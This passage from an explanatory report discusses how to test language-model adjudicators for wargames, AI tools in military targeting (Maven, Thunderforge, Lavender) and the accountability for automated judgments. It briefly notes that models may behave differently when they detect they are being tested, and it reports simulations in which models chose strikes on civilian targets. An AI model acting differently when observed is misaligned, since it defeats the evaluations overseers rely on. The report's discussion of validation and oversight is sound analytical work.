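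Above all, the experiment doesn't measure whether any ruling was right. The players put their chance of success at about 59 per cent on average, while the rulebook gave their moves 74 per cent and the models gave them between 67 and 77 per cent. The players may have underestimated their chances, or every adjudicator may have been too generous. No human referee has ruled on the same moves, and a referee's rulings would also be only opinions.

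### Re-running, swapping and rewording

An organiser can test her own adjudicator in much the same way. It makes sense to start with the tests that need the fewest resources, and to use the exact model version, settings and instructions planned for the game. If she changes any of these afterwards, she will need to repeat the tests.

The tester should first re-run a set of moves with the dice fixed and measure the noise floor, which is the share of outcomes that change anyway. Forty moves aren't enough. If six outcomes change, the measured noise floor is 15 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 29 per cent. With 400 moves and 60 changes, the range narrows to between 12 and 19 per cent. If the adjudicator writes a story instead of setting odds, the tester has to decide beforehand what counts as a change, such as a different side holding the bridge or Red's losses differing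 by more than ten men.

Some moves are worth adjudicating many times because the rest of the game depends on them. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) suggests pausing a simulation just before a critical decision and running that decision repeatedly. The suggestion is for models that act as players, but it suits rulings equally well.

Re-running an adjudicator can show that an outcome was an accident of one run, but not that a consistent ruling is a good one. A combat model that uses the same random numbers gives the same result every time, even if its tables are nonsense. Changing the inputs slightly is a more useful test for combat models, because small differences can reverse the outcome of a battle.

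Next, she can have a model from another developer rule on the same moves. She should compare the number of changed rulings with the average of the two noise floors, and check whether the changes favour one side or one kind of move. Sometimes the choice of model makes little difference. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of language models playing strategy games, four models from three developers scored the same 869 records of players' reasoning and ranked the 13 players in almost the same order. But those models used fixed scoring criteria, and a ruling on a bluff leaves much more room to disagree.

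Agreement between models doesn't prove they are right, because developers train them on much of the same text. In Epstein's separate benchmark on Australian clinical policy, eight AI systems gave the same wrong answer to a question, and an AI checking the answer key accepted their answer even though the policy document contradicted it.

The third test is to reword moves without changing the facts. Chen and colleagues found with the horror game that a claim of expertise or a bogus reason can win a player a better ruling. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) has a good design for this kind of test, although it too studies players rather than adjudicators. The researchers wrote nine rounds of a crisis between two invented countries and asked models to choose only the tenth move. Every model received the same history and only the language of the prompt varied, so earlier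 moves couldn't explain a difference in the choice.

In the bridge example, the organiser could keep the record fixed and translate the bluff, shorten it, or swap the names Blue and Red. She should run each version several times, because a single changed ruling may be due to chance. If a change shifts the average odds by more than the odds vary across repeated runs of the original wording, the adjudicator is responding to something it should ignore. The test doesn't show which version got the right odds, and it finds only the biases that someone thought to test for.

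Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, a problem raised by *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026). The organiser should therefore make test moves look like ordinary ones and put some in the middle of a rehearsal.

### Comparing rulings with past battles and with people

These tests compare a ruling only with the adjudicator itself or another one like it, so the organiser also needs evidence from the world. Professional Wargaming's *Dice, Risk & Adjudication*, a set of slides by Major Tom Mouat of the UK Defence Academy, lists possible sources of odds, including weapons trials, historical analysis, the experience of the forces and personal judgment. Trials can provide a missile's reliability, for instance. Mouat puts politics, morale, influence and cyber operations among the things that cannot be measured because of human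 nature or a lack of data.

It therefore helps to break a ruling into parts. The organiser can check how far a patrol walks in an hour or how well a jammer blocks a radio, but she can't check in the same way whether forty men would go home. A good score on the measurable parts is little evidence that the adjudicator is right about the men.

She can also give the adjudicator the situation before a past battle and ask for a ruling. It should receive only what someone could have known at the time, because models can fit old battles very well when a tester supplies the actual hit rates. A language model's training data probably also includes how the battle ended, so she can change the names, dates and terrain and ask again. If the model gives the historical result much better odds when the battle is recognisable, some of its apparent skill was memory. Battles fought after the model was trained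 avoid this problem, but they are few, and early accounts of them are often unreliable.

A single battle can't show whether an adjudicator's odds were right. If it gives an attack a 70 per cent chance and the attack fails, the ruling may still have been sound. A tester needs many battles that received similar odds. Out of fifty attacks rated at 70 per cent, about 35 should have succeeded, but anywhere from 29 to 41 would be unsurprising. If the true chance were 60 per cent, about 30 would succeed, which is within that range, so even fifty battles may not distinguish the two. For a specific situation, such as a bluff at a river crossing, fifty well-documented and comparable cases would be very hard to find.

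For most rulings on open-ended moves, the organiser will have to rely on human referees instead. Several referees should rule on the same moves, with the same information as the program and without seeing its answers or each other's. Epstein plans to have two wargamers do this for 40 rulings. That would be a useful start, but five would be better, because if only two referees rule and they disagree, nobody can tell which of them is unusual.

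The organiser can judge the program's disagreement with the referees against their disagreement with one another. Suppose that two referees give different outcomes on 20 per cent of moves on average. If the program differs from a referee on 22 per cent, it behaves roughly like one more referee. If it differs on 40 per cent, the organiser should check what those moves have in common. She might find, for example, that the program treats every bluff as genuine.

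The program may occasionally be right where the referees are wrong, so experts should discuss the disputed rulings before learning who made them. Even then, the comparison shows only whether the program agrees with these referees. If they all learned the same mistaken doctrine, a program that shares the mistake will score very well.

### Overrides and the rulings behind a conclusion

Testing should continue during the game, which requires a record of each move. *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) describes a text adventure in which a model turns players' words into moves. For each move, the program records what the player wrote, what the model proposed, and what a fixed set of rules accepted. A similar record would let a wargame organiser see, for example, that the model turned "keep the trucks well back" into a distance of two kilometres. The record should also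 include the ruling, the reasons given for it, and any override.

Ordinary programs can check some of this. *TextCraft* (2026), which describes a strategy game for language models, used scripts to compare orders and attacks with the recorded situation in all 900 games of a tournament. In the 270 games that the three best models played, the scripts found no breach of the rules for resources, terrain, speed or weapon range. None of the 19,925 attack orders aimed at a target outside the player's view. A similar check would catch a language-model adjudicator that moves a unit twice, but it shows only that a game followed its own rules, so it would miss an unrealistic rule that lets a pistol destroy a tank.

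Overrides show where people disagreed with the program, but a low number may mean either that the rulings were good or that the staff were too busy or too trusting to question them. An organiser who relies on quick checks like those in the army college's trial can plant ten bad rulings in a rehearsal and count how many the staff catch. If they catch only three, an evening without overrides is very weak evidence that the rulings were good. She should also record which side each override helped, because the staff, rather than the program, may be biased.

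Finally, before anyone acts on a conclusion, the organiser should count the rulings it depends on. Epstein did this for the four findings of his exercise. One finding, that the next generation of AI agents took up its predecessors' work, depended on only 15 of the 378 rulings. It held in six of the nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and the count changed for every adjudicator that Epstein re-ran. Another finding, that the parties adopted a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games under every adjudicator, although one re-run reduced the count to eight.

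Conclusions based on small counts are risky because an adjudicator's rulings can change between runs. Suppose a conclusion depends on one ruling in each of nine games, and the rulings vary independently. With a noise floor of 15 per cent, a re-run has a 77 per cent chance of changing at least one of the nine. With a noise floor of 3 per cent, the chance is 24 per cent.

The number of rulings isn't a complete guide, however. One of Epstein's findings depended on only 11 rulings and never changed by more than one game, perhaps because the moves being ruled on had very good odds. A large number of rulings also doesn't protect against bias. If the adjudicator is slightly too generous to Blue in all 190 rulings, the errors add up instead of cancelling.

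### The demand for a safety case

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it is auditable if an outsider can check the evidence. Nuclear operators and railways have used safety cases for decades. At the bridge, the organiser might claim that her adjudicator is good enough to compare two plans for crossing the river, and cite the re-runs and the comparison with referees as evidence. She would also have to say what it isn't good enough for, such as predicting whether Red's government will negotiate.

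Besides escalation caused by rulings, Matlin names four ways such games can fail. One is decision laundering. A headquarters that already wants to attack the bridge could run the game, get a success, and present its own preference as an independent result. It doesn't need to falsify anything, because it can write the instructions and rerun the game until it likes the answer. Epstein cites the 2017 working group on wargame validity, which contrasted valid games with those that look sound but mislead whoever relies on them. A complete record of the runs, including those with unwanted results, makes laundering much harder.

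Another problem is adjudication opacity, where nobody can tell why a move succeeded. Logging the model's reasons helps only partly. Testers can also remove one fact at a time, such as the jamming at the bridge, to see whether the ruling changes, but this is slow.

Role collapse is a risk when one model plays several roles that should be separate. A model playing Red might become too agreeable and hand over a bridge, or the adjudicator might decide what Red would do and then rule on its own decision. Giving each role its own record, and perhaps a different model, should reduce the problem.

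The last is a failure of strategic imagination, where the game never goes beyond familiar situations. This is especially hard to test for. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody can "draw up a list of things that would not occur to him". An organiser can submit strange moves from obscure campaigns and see how the adjudicator handles them, but she can't submit a move that nobody has thought of. Schelling was talking about people, so replacing the program with a human referee doesn't solve the problem.

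Matlin thinks ordinary benchmarks are not enough for a safety case and that, for now, open-ended wargames should be used to stress-test AI agents that influence decisions. This standard is reasonable when a conclusion depends on the rulings, but it seems too broad for every game. When the army college's model flagged a fuel shortage, the planners could check the figures themselves, so the model's reliability as an adjudicator hardly mattered.

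Human referees vary too, and people seldom test them. *Midway to Milliseconds*, a report by the policy group ARI, says that American defence leaders complain of unsound adjudication methods, that current games are hard to replicate, and that the central archive is full of half-documented ones. War on the Rocks noted in September 2026 that players' backgrounds and their physical and mental states also vary, and that even a well-funded human game couldn't run enough experiments to account for everything. It makes little sense to reject a program for reversing 15 per cent of its own rulings if nobody knows how often a human referee would reverse hers.

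The reply is fair, and a program should have to match good referees rather than be right every time. But it should still be tested, because a popular model could make the same mistake in every headquarters that uses it, whereas referees make different mistakes and a college can spread these around by rotating them. A model is also far easier to test. Epstein collected 2,194 repeat rulings, which would exhaust any referee, who would also remember many of the moves the second time.

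Compton and colleagues, writing in War on the Rocks, warn that adding technology to a wargame doesn't necessarily make it more rigorous. An organiser who buys an automated adjudicator and never tests it has added only speed. If she tests it and finds that it disagrees with her referees no more than they disagree with each other, she has a good reason to let it rule, at least on the kinds of moves she tested.

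## Which judgments are handed to machines in real operations

A ruling in a wargame decides the outcome, such as who holds a bridge, so it may be unrealistic but can't be false within the game. In a war, events decide the outcome. A program can only judge what is there, what will happen or what has happened, and it can be wrong about any of these.

Software errors in real operations can also kill people. The controllers of Millennium Challenge 2002 could restore a sunken fleet because the losses were simulated. If software mistakes a bus on a bridge for a troop carrier and a pilot fires on it, no referee can reverse the passengers' deaths. Investigators may find the fault afterwards, but that can only help prevent later errors.

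Judgments in war are in one respect easier to check than rulings in a game, because they concern real events. Nobody can establish how many men of an imaginary Red company would have gone home. Somebody can find out whether a vehicle was a bus by going to look, though the answer often comes after the decision.

A delegated determination is a judgment that an automated system makes in real operations, such as classifying a radar track as hostile. Human approval is a person's decision to accept or reject that judgment before anyone uses force. The person's contribution depends largely on how much time she has and what she can see besides the system's output.

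### Six judgments in one operation

Suppose the attack on the bridge is real. Blue's staff must first predict how their plan will fare. Programs can now draft a plan, simulate it and compare it with alternatives. The commander approves the plan and usually has hours or days to consider it, but armed forces want to move much faster. The US Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, an experimental program meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

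Next, someone has to identify what is on the bridge. The Pentagon's Maven project began in 2017 with software that searches drone video and alerts an analyst when it finds an object of interest. The analyst then decides whether the software has identified it correctly. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in May that the Maven Smart System and a companion data platform had helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the war with Iran and had cut targeting times from days to seconds. Stanley also said that coordinating targets across the region now takes hours instead of weeks, so the figure of seconds probably covers only part of the process. The Conversation's *Gaza war* cites a Bloomberg report that a Maven operator can sign off 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour, or one every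 two minutes, without it.

Identifying something doesn't establish that it is hostile. A Red army truck on the bridge may be carrying wounded men. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, makes the same point about facial recognition, which can identify a person but not determine whether he is a civilian or too badly hurt to fight. In a planned strike, analysts and commanders may have days to decide whether a target is hostile. In air defence, software can classify a track as a threat from its flight path and its failure to answer a friendly signal. The crew may then have less than a minute to approve an engagement or, in automatic operation, may only be able to stop it.

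When a strike might harm civilians, software can estimate how many people are in a building and how many of them a bomb would probably kill. Commanders normally decide whether the target justifies that many deaths. They may have days to decide on a planned strike but only minutes if the target is about to drive away.

Language models may influence this decision too if a headquarters lets them rank the options. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which models commanded the forces. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average simulated civilian toll that the models accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. These are old, general-purpose models, so the numbers are weak evidence about current military systems. But a headquarters that replaces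 one model with another may unintentionally change how much civilian harm its recommended plans involve.

After a strike, someone has to assess the damage and decide whether to strike again. Software can help by comparing images from before and after, and an analyst normally confirms the result. The analyst may have hours or days, but a crew under missile attack has to judge at once whether its first interceptor worked. Less public information is available about this step. Stanley counts the targets that American forces struck but doesn't report how many strikes had the intended effect or who assessed them.

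The last judgment is attribution, which matters most when an attacker can hide, as in a cyberattack. Programs can help match an attack to earlier ones, but there is little public evidence that governments let them decide whom to blame. Political leaders usually approve an accusation. Investigators may need days or longer to support it, and leaders may have to respond before then. In an exercise that RAND ran four times, participants had to advise the US president about a massive cyberattack before anyone knew who was behind it. About a week later in the game, they learned that the attack came from AI agents outside anyone's control.

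### From a simulated result to a real order

The first of these judgments, predicting how a plan will fare, is closest to adjudicating a wargame, and the same software can do both. The best-documented example is Thunderforge, which the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025. Scale AI leads the project, using language models from Microsoft and the Lattice software from the defence company Anduril. DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reports that the Pentagon wanted a system to draft plans and orders, wargame the alternatives automatically, and compare their advantages and risks. The first users were the American headquarters for the Pacific and for Europe.

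The Pacific headquarters planned to use Thunderforge in June 2025 during Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its staff face a simulated enemy. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) quotes Bob Stephenson, an official of the command, as saying that Thunderforge would contribute simulations and assessments of possible plans. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news item about a Scale AI book, reports that it was in use at both headquarters by October 2026. The item also reports that planning teams analysed a mission 36 per cent faster in independent tests, with results at least as good as those of other teams, and that agents build in hours a simulation that used to take specialists weeks. The 36 per cent figure comes from the vendor's marketing, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, which doesn't name the testers. The test results concern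 the planners' speed and the quality of their work, not the accuracy of the simulations' predictions.

A simplified example shows how a simulated result can support a real order. A planner asks for ways to get a battalion across the river by Friday. The agents collect data such as the load each bridge can carry, and propose a northern and a southern crossing. They turn both into simulation inputs and run each several hundred times. The northern crossing succeeds in 70 per cent of the runs and the southern one in 55 per cent. The program writes a comparison, a staff officer shortens it to one slide, the commander chooses the north, and the program drafts the order.

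Suppose the northern crossing does better only because the simulation assumes that Red has no reserve nearby. In a game, that assumption would be true and the players would meet no reserve, but there may be one at the real river. The commander has approved a plan that depends on the assumption, perhaps without seeing it, because it was in the simulation's data and not on the slide.

People are supposed to catch such problems. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* quotes Scale AI's promise that the tools will be "always under human oversight". In IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, Dan Tadross of Scale AI says that operators would stop managing each process and instead apply their judgment to the options the system generates. This is a sensible way to save time if the options are good, but a commander who compares two crossings may not ask about a third that the program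 left out.

Bryce Goodman, who led the project for the Pentagon, acknowledged that a language model can produce a plan that seems thoughtful but makes no sense, such as one that sends a warship through Australia. Staff officers will notice an error like that, but they are much less likely to notice that a 70 per cent chance should have been 50. They can ask which assumption would reverse the ranking if it were wrong, and run the comparison again without it. During the operation they can also compare early events with the simulation. If scouts find a Red reserve that it did not include, the 70 per cent estimate no longer applies.

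Wargames and operational planning increasingly use the same software. The Army college's language-model adjudicator ran on Vantage, which Drinkall lists among the Pentagon's systems for supporting real decisions, and the Air Force promotes WarMatrix for operational plans as well as wargames. Sharing software saves a headquarters from entering everything twice, but it also makes it easy to reuse in a real plan a result that was produced only to give players something to react to. War on the Rocks criticized commentators for a similar mistake when they treated a study of language models in simulated crises as proof of what AI would do in real ones.

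### The USS Vincennes

People can also make the wrong judgment when the machine has the right data. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing 290 people, after its crew mistook the plane for an F-14 fighter (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) used recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, computers and weapons, to compare the computers' data with what the crew said, almost second by second.

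The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. The radar picked it up 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". The airliner's transponder, which answers electronic queries about an aircraft's identity, was sending a code that civilian aircraft use. But another operator, using a separate device, saw a code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14. The device didn't follow the airliner automatically, and he had left it set to the area around the airfield, so he had probably picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis never recorded the military code for Flight 655.

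An officer stood up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised his hand in acknowledgment. The ship had detected no fighter radar, so Rogers held his fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, even though his air-warfare officer had asked to shoot. The aircraft didn't answer repeated radio warnings.

When the airliner was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began reporting that it was descending towards the ship, and he ended up shouting. It was actually climbing through 12,000 feet at about 380 knots, as the display at his own station would have shown. Crew members later remembered 7,800 feet and 445 knots. The air-warfare officer passed the report to the captain, Rogers, without checking his own display, and later said "I had no reason to doubt them". The captain's large screens couldn't show altitude. Rogers fired when the airliner was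 about ten miles away, about three minutes and forty seconds after he first heard of it.

So it was people who mistook an airliner for a fighter and then reported a descent that their instruments contradicted. Medical experts who joined the investigation suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person who already expects an attack rejects information that doesn't fit. But the equipment made these mistakes easier, because one operator had to re-aim his device by hand and the captain couldn't see the altitude at a glance.

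The wrong speed may have had a more mundane cause, a changed track number. The *Vincennes* first tracked the airliner as number 4474, and the system then changed the number to 4131. Two minutes before the launch, an operator called up 4474 and got a different aircraft, 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. Others may also have used the old number and read that aircraft's speed.

The investigators thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. His superiors disagreed about how much the false descent mattered. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the last report may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't, because an unidentified aircraft that kept coming would have looked dangerous at any altitude. Crowe may be right about Rogers, but the captain of the frigate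 *Sides*, who was tracking the same aircraft, decided it was no threat. He had less reason to hurry, since its course wouldn't take it over his ship.

The first damage assessments correctly reported that an aircraft had been destroyed but repeated the crew's error about what it was. Twenty-five minutes after the launch, the *Vincennes* reported that it had brought down an F-14, and the task force confirmed the kill eight minutes later. Nearly eight hours passed before the task force, in a further report, called the aircraft a "probable" F-14 and mentioned that Flight 655 was overdue in Dubai.

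### Patriot in 2003

When Patriot units shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, their computers made the first mistake. Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify what the radar detects and show the operator the results as icons on a screen. On 22 March a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, and Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that another shot down an American fighter in a separate incident. Three airmen died in the two incidents.

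The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system had classified one aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. The crews accepted these classifications. The board noted that the system was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", because links to other radars and headquarters were poor. A crew that doubted a classification would therefore often have had trouble checking it.

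Central Command blamed the Tornado's transponder and concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules, according to the Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. A faulty transponder may explain why the Patriot didn't recognise a friendly aircraft, but not why the software mistook it for a missile. The identification system's weakness was already known. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that the system had identified too few aircraft in earlier tests in the region, and recommended that crews operate Patriot manually.

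In a third incident, a Patriot radar tracked an American fighter, and the pilot mistook the radar for an enemy missile site and attacked it.

The numbers help explain how a fairly reliable system could do this. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots were defending. Two aircraft in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so Patriots spared 99.995 per cent of the friendly flights. But if the nine missiles and the two aircraft are counted together, 18 per cent of these targets were friendly. When almost everything in the sky is friendly, even a very low error rate can make a substantial share of the alarms false. (False warnings of nuclear attack pose the same problem, since real attacks are rarer still.)

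The board still called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and none caused damage or casualties among coalition forces. The board counted eight of the interceptions as successes based on observations from other sensors, and judged the ninth a probable success. It thought that largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but had been poorly suited to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

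### Lavender in Gaza

Patriot and Aegis crews had only minutes or seconds to decide, but in the most disputed case, Israeli officers chose when to bomb many of the people targeted. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published that April in the Israeli magazine +972, reported on a program that marked suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as possible targets. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that the program marked as many as 37,000 people.

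*Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war may explain thousands* (Meyer, 2024) summarises the officers' account of Lavender, a system that had learned the characteristics of known militants from photographs, phone data, social contacts and similar information. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and people with high scores became potential targets. The training data included some civil defence workers, whose phone contacts and movements might well resemble those of militants.

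One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the target was male. At that speed, one person could get through 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The officers knew that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, which would be 3,700 people on a list that long, though the army didn't attack everyone on it. Checking for men would catch a woman whom the program had marked by mistake, but not a man it had wrongly marked because of whom he knew.

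The error rate is uncertain. Ynetnews reports that the intelligence unit estimated the program's accuracy at 90 per cent by checking a random sample of its predictions, so the figure depends on the size of the sample and on whom the checkers counted as a militant.

The officers also said that the army usually attacked people at home, at night, and used other automated systems to track when they got home. For junior militants, according to Meyer's summary, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths per target. Some programs' counts of the people in a building were often wrong. On this account, software made errors about who was a militant and who else was in the house, but people decided to tolerate a known error rate, to check for only 20 seconds, and to accept those deaths.

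The Israel Defense Forces reject this account. In a reply last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing existing intelligence and denies that the database is a list of people soldiers may attack. A second system, Habsora, suggests buildings and other objects for analysts to investigate. The IDF says its rules require a trained analyst to identify every target and an authorised intelligence officer to approve it. An operational commander then weighs the expected civilian harm in each case and decides whether to strike. If so, an analyst or an officer made every misidentification, however the analyst came across the name.

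The two accounts contradict each other on some points, such as whether the army set a standard number of acceptable deaths. On others both may be true, because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require and the officers describe what they did. For example, an analyst who looks at a name for 20 seconds has formally identified the target herself. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders can't settle the matter without access to the systems, but says the evidence suggests that Israel used AI more for speed than for accuracy. The IDF gives no figures for how long analysts spend on a suggestion or how often they reject one. Those figures would probably be the best evidence of whether human approval meant much.

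### The case for delegation

Despite these cases, missile defence provides a strong argument for letting machines make some of these judgments. Crowe defended sending an Aegis cruiser to the Gulf on the grounds that Iran could launch Silkworm anti-ship missiles at a few minutes' notice, and they would arrive in seconds. A missile flying ten miles a minute that appears 15 miles from a ship will hit it in 90 seconds. Two attempts to shoot it down, at 30 seconds each, leave the crew 30 seconds for everything else. If eight missiles arrive together, a crew that considers each one separately will lose the ship.

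People also judge badly when they are tired or frightened. Stanley recalls that before Maven, intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Software doesn't get tired or frightened. On the *Vincennes*, the computer had the correct altitude throughout, while trained crew members convinced one another that the aircraft was descending.

An automatic *Vincennes* might still have shot down the airliner. Crowe pointed out that Aegis couldn't tell what type of aircraft it was tracking. Its designers would have needed a rule for an unidentified aircraft that approaches during a battle and ignores warnings. Under a rule to fire at ten miles, the same people would have died.

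The argument is strongest when engineers can test the system on the task it will actually do. An army can fly aircraft of known identity past a radar and count the mistakes, which nobody can do for a bluff in a wargame. But showing that errors are rare takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that a Patriot would shoot down fewer than one friendly aircraft in 20,000 sorties, testers would need about 60,000 sorties without a single error, and the result would hold only for similar conditions. Simulated flights can add to the total, but then the confidence depends on how realistic the simulation is.

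Whether delegation saves lives also depends on how many enemy missiles and friendly aircraft are in the air. Suppose that automatic operation shoots down one friendly aircraft in 20,000 sorties, while manual operation shoots down one in 100,000 but lets through an extra 5 per cent of enemy missiles because crews are slower. Over 41,000 sorties, manual operation saves between one and two aircraft. If the enemy fires nine missiles, it also lets through about half a missile more on average, so the choice is close. If the enemy fires 500, it lets through 25 more, and insisting on human approval would be very hard to defend. The Defense Science Board expected future wars to bring missiles and hostile aircraft at the same time, so crews would need to be able to switch modes during a battle and to practise doing so.

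This reasoning doesn't apply to Lavender. Waiting could lose a ship when a missile is 90 seconds away, but officers who take another hour to check the name of a man asleep at home may lose only the chance to strike him. The time pressure came from the number of targets the army wanted, and commanders could change that number. Delegation might still be justified if the software identified militants more accurately than analysts did with the same information, but a 90 per cent accuracy rate doesn't show that unless somebody also measures the analysts' accuracy.

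Machines can also help without making the decision. The altitude in Aegis contradicted what the air-warfare officer was telling his captain. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing on the large screen whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A program could go further and sound an alarm when a crew member enters a report that conflicts with the radar. Rogers would still have had to decide for himself in the same few minutes, but he would have known the aircraft was climbing.

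## Who answers for an automated judgment

When an automated judgment gets the wrong people killed, everyone involved can usually blame somebody else. Suppose software watching the bridge mistakes a bus for a troop carrier and labels it "troop carrier, 92 per cent" on an operator's screen. Her commander has ordered strikes on troop carriers at the crossing, and she has a long queue of proposed strikes to review. She approves this one after 20 seconds, and the missile kills thirty passengers.

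The operator can say that her army trained her to trust the software. The commander relied on the operator, the lawyers who reviewed the software saw good test results, and the company delivered what the contract specified. Some philosophers think such cases can leave a responsibility gap, in which an automated system causes a wrong but holding anyone responsible would be unfair. Lawyers assess each party's responsibility separately, because their duties differ.

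### Five legal tests

Many of these duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Iran never ratified it, but the US government accepts that it must still take precautions before an attack.

Under Article 57, whoever plans or decides on an attack must do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military, and must call off the attack if the target turns out not to be. Governments generally take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military circumstances. The operator probably should have asked for a second look at the bus if a drone overhead could have provided one, but she may not have had time if the supposed troop carrier seemed about to open fire on Blue's engineers.

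Automation makes this test harder to apply. The Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but no treaty settles whether a label given with 92 per cent confidence leaves doubt. How much the operator can feasibly check also depends on the length of a queue that somebody else controls. Even if she broke the rule, she probably didn't commit a war crime. Prosecutors would have to show that she attacked civilians on purpose or, in some courts, recklessly, and she believed she was attacking soldiers. Her army could still discipline her for carelessness.

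Article 57 also applies to the commander, who decided to attack troop carriers at the crossing and to use this software to find them. A separate doctrine, command responsibility, makes commanders answer for their subordinates' crimes. Under the International Criminal Court's version, a commander is liable only if she knew or should have known that her forces were committing crimes or about to, and failed to do what she reasonably could to prevent or punish them. This is hard to apply to the attack on the bus, because software can't commit a crime and the operator made an honest mistake, so there may be no crime for the commander to answer for. But if the same software has already hit three buses and she keeps using it, her own decision to carry on may be reckless.

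The weapons reviewer works under Article 36, which requires a state to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty falls on the state, so the reviewer rarely faces more than professional consequences. A program that only proposes targets may not count as a weapon, so nobody would have to review it. If engineers update the program every fortnight, a review of one version may be of little use in judging the version that labelled the bus.

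The developer has the fewest duties under the law of war. An engineer who knowingly helps someone commit a war crime can be an accomplice, but writing a poor classifier isn't enough. The passengers' families might sue the company over a defective product, but they would have little chance in the United States. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected claims by families of the *Vincennes*'s victims, including claims against the companies that built the ship's Aegis system. The army can still hold the company to its contract.

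The test for responsibility is simplest for the state. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is always attributable to it, whether a sergeant or a program classified the bus, and no individual has to be found guilty first. The state can still argue that its forces did everything feasible, and that the killing was therefore a tragic mistake and not a breach.

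Winning that argument may hardly matter, because victims can seldom bring a foreign state before a court. The United States paid $61.8 million for the Iranians who died on Flight 655, but it did so through a settlement eight years later, without admitting legal liability.

The law leaves a smaller gap than the bus example might suggest. It lacks both a good way to punish an individual for carelessness with software and a court that could make the state pay.

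### Sparrow's argument and the reply

The best-known argument for a moral gap comes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender. In his example, the aircraft has not malfunctioned, but has chosen to kill them for reasons of its own.

Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because we owe at least that much to the people we kill. He first considers the programmers. They may have warned the buyer that the aircraft would sometimes attack the wrong people, in which case the buyer took the risk. If the aircraft learns from experience, the programmers also couldn't have predicted what it would do, and blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

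The commander sent the aircraft, and armies do hold officers responsible for shells that go astray. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less her orders explain what it did, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame her. Sparrow thinks the aircraft can't be held responsible either, because that would require being able to punish it, and only something that can suffer can be punished. Since nobody is left to hold responsible, he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

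The argument depends on its claim about the commander. Critics reply that whoever fields a system answers for its foreseeable errors, even if she can't predict each one. Suppose tests show that 2 per cent of the vehicles labelled "troop carrier" are civilian. A commander who attacks 1,000 such vehicles doesn't know which labels are wrong, but she knows that about twenty of the attacks will be mistakes. Similarly, we blame a man who drives with bad brakes if he hits someone, even though he couldn't know whom he would hit.

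Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, deny that responsibility is the crucial question. They ask instead whether a weapon distributes the risks of war fairly, and think some autonomous weapons could do so.

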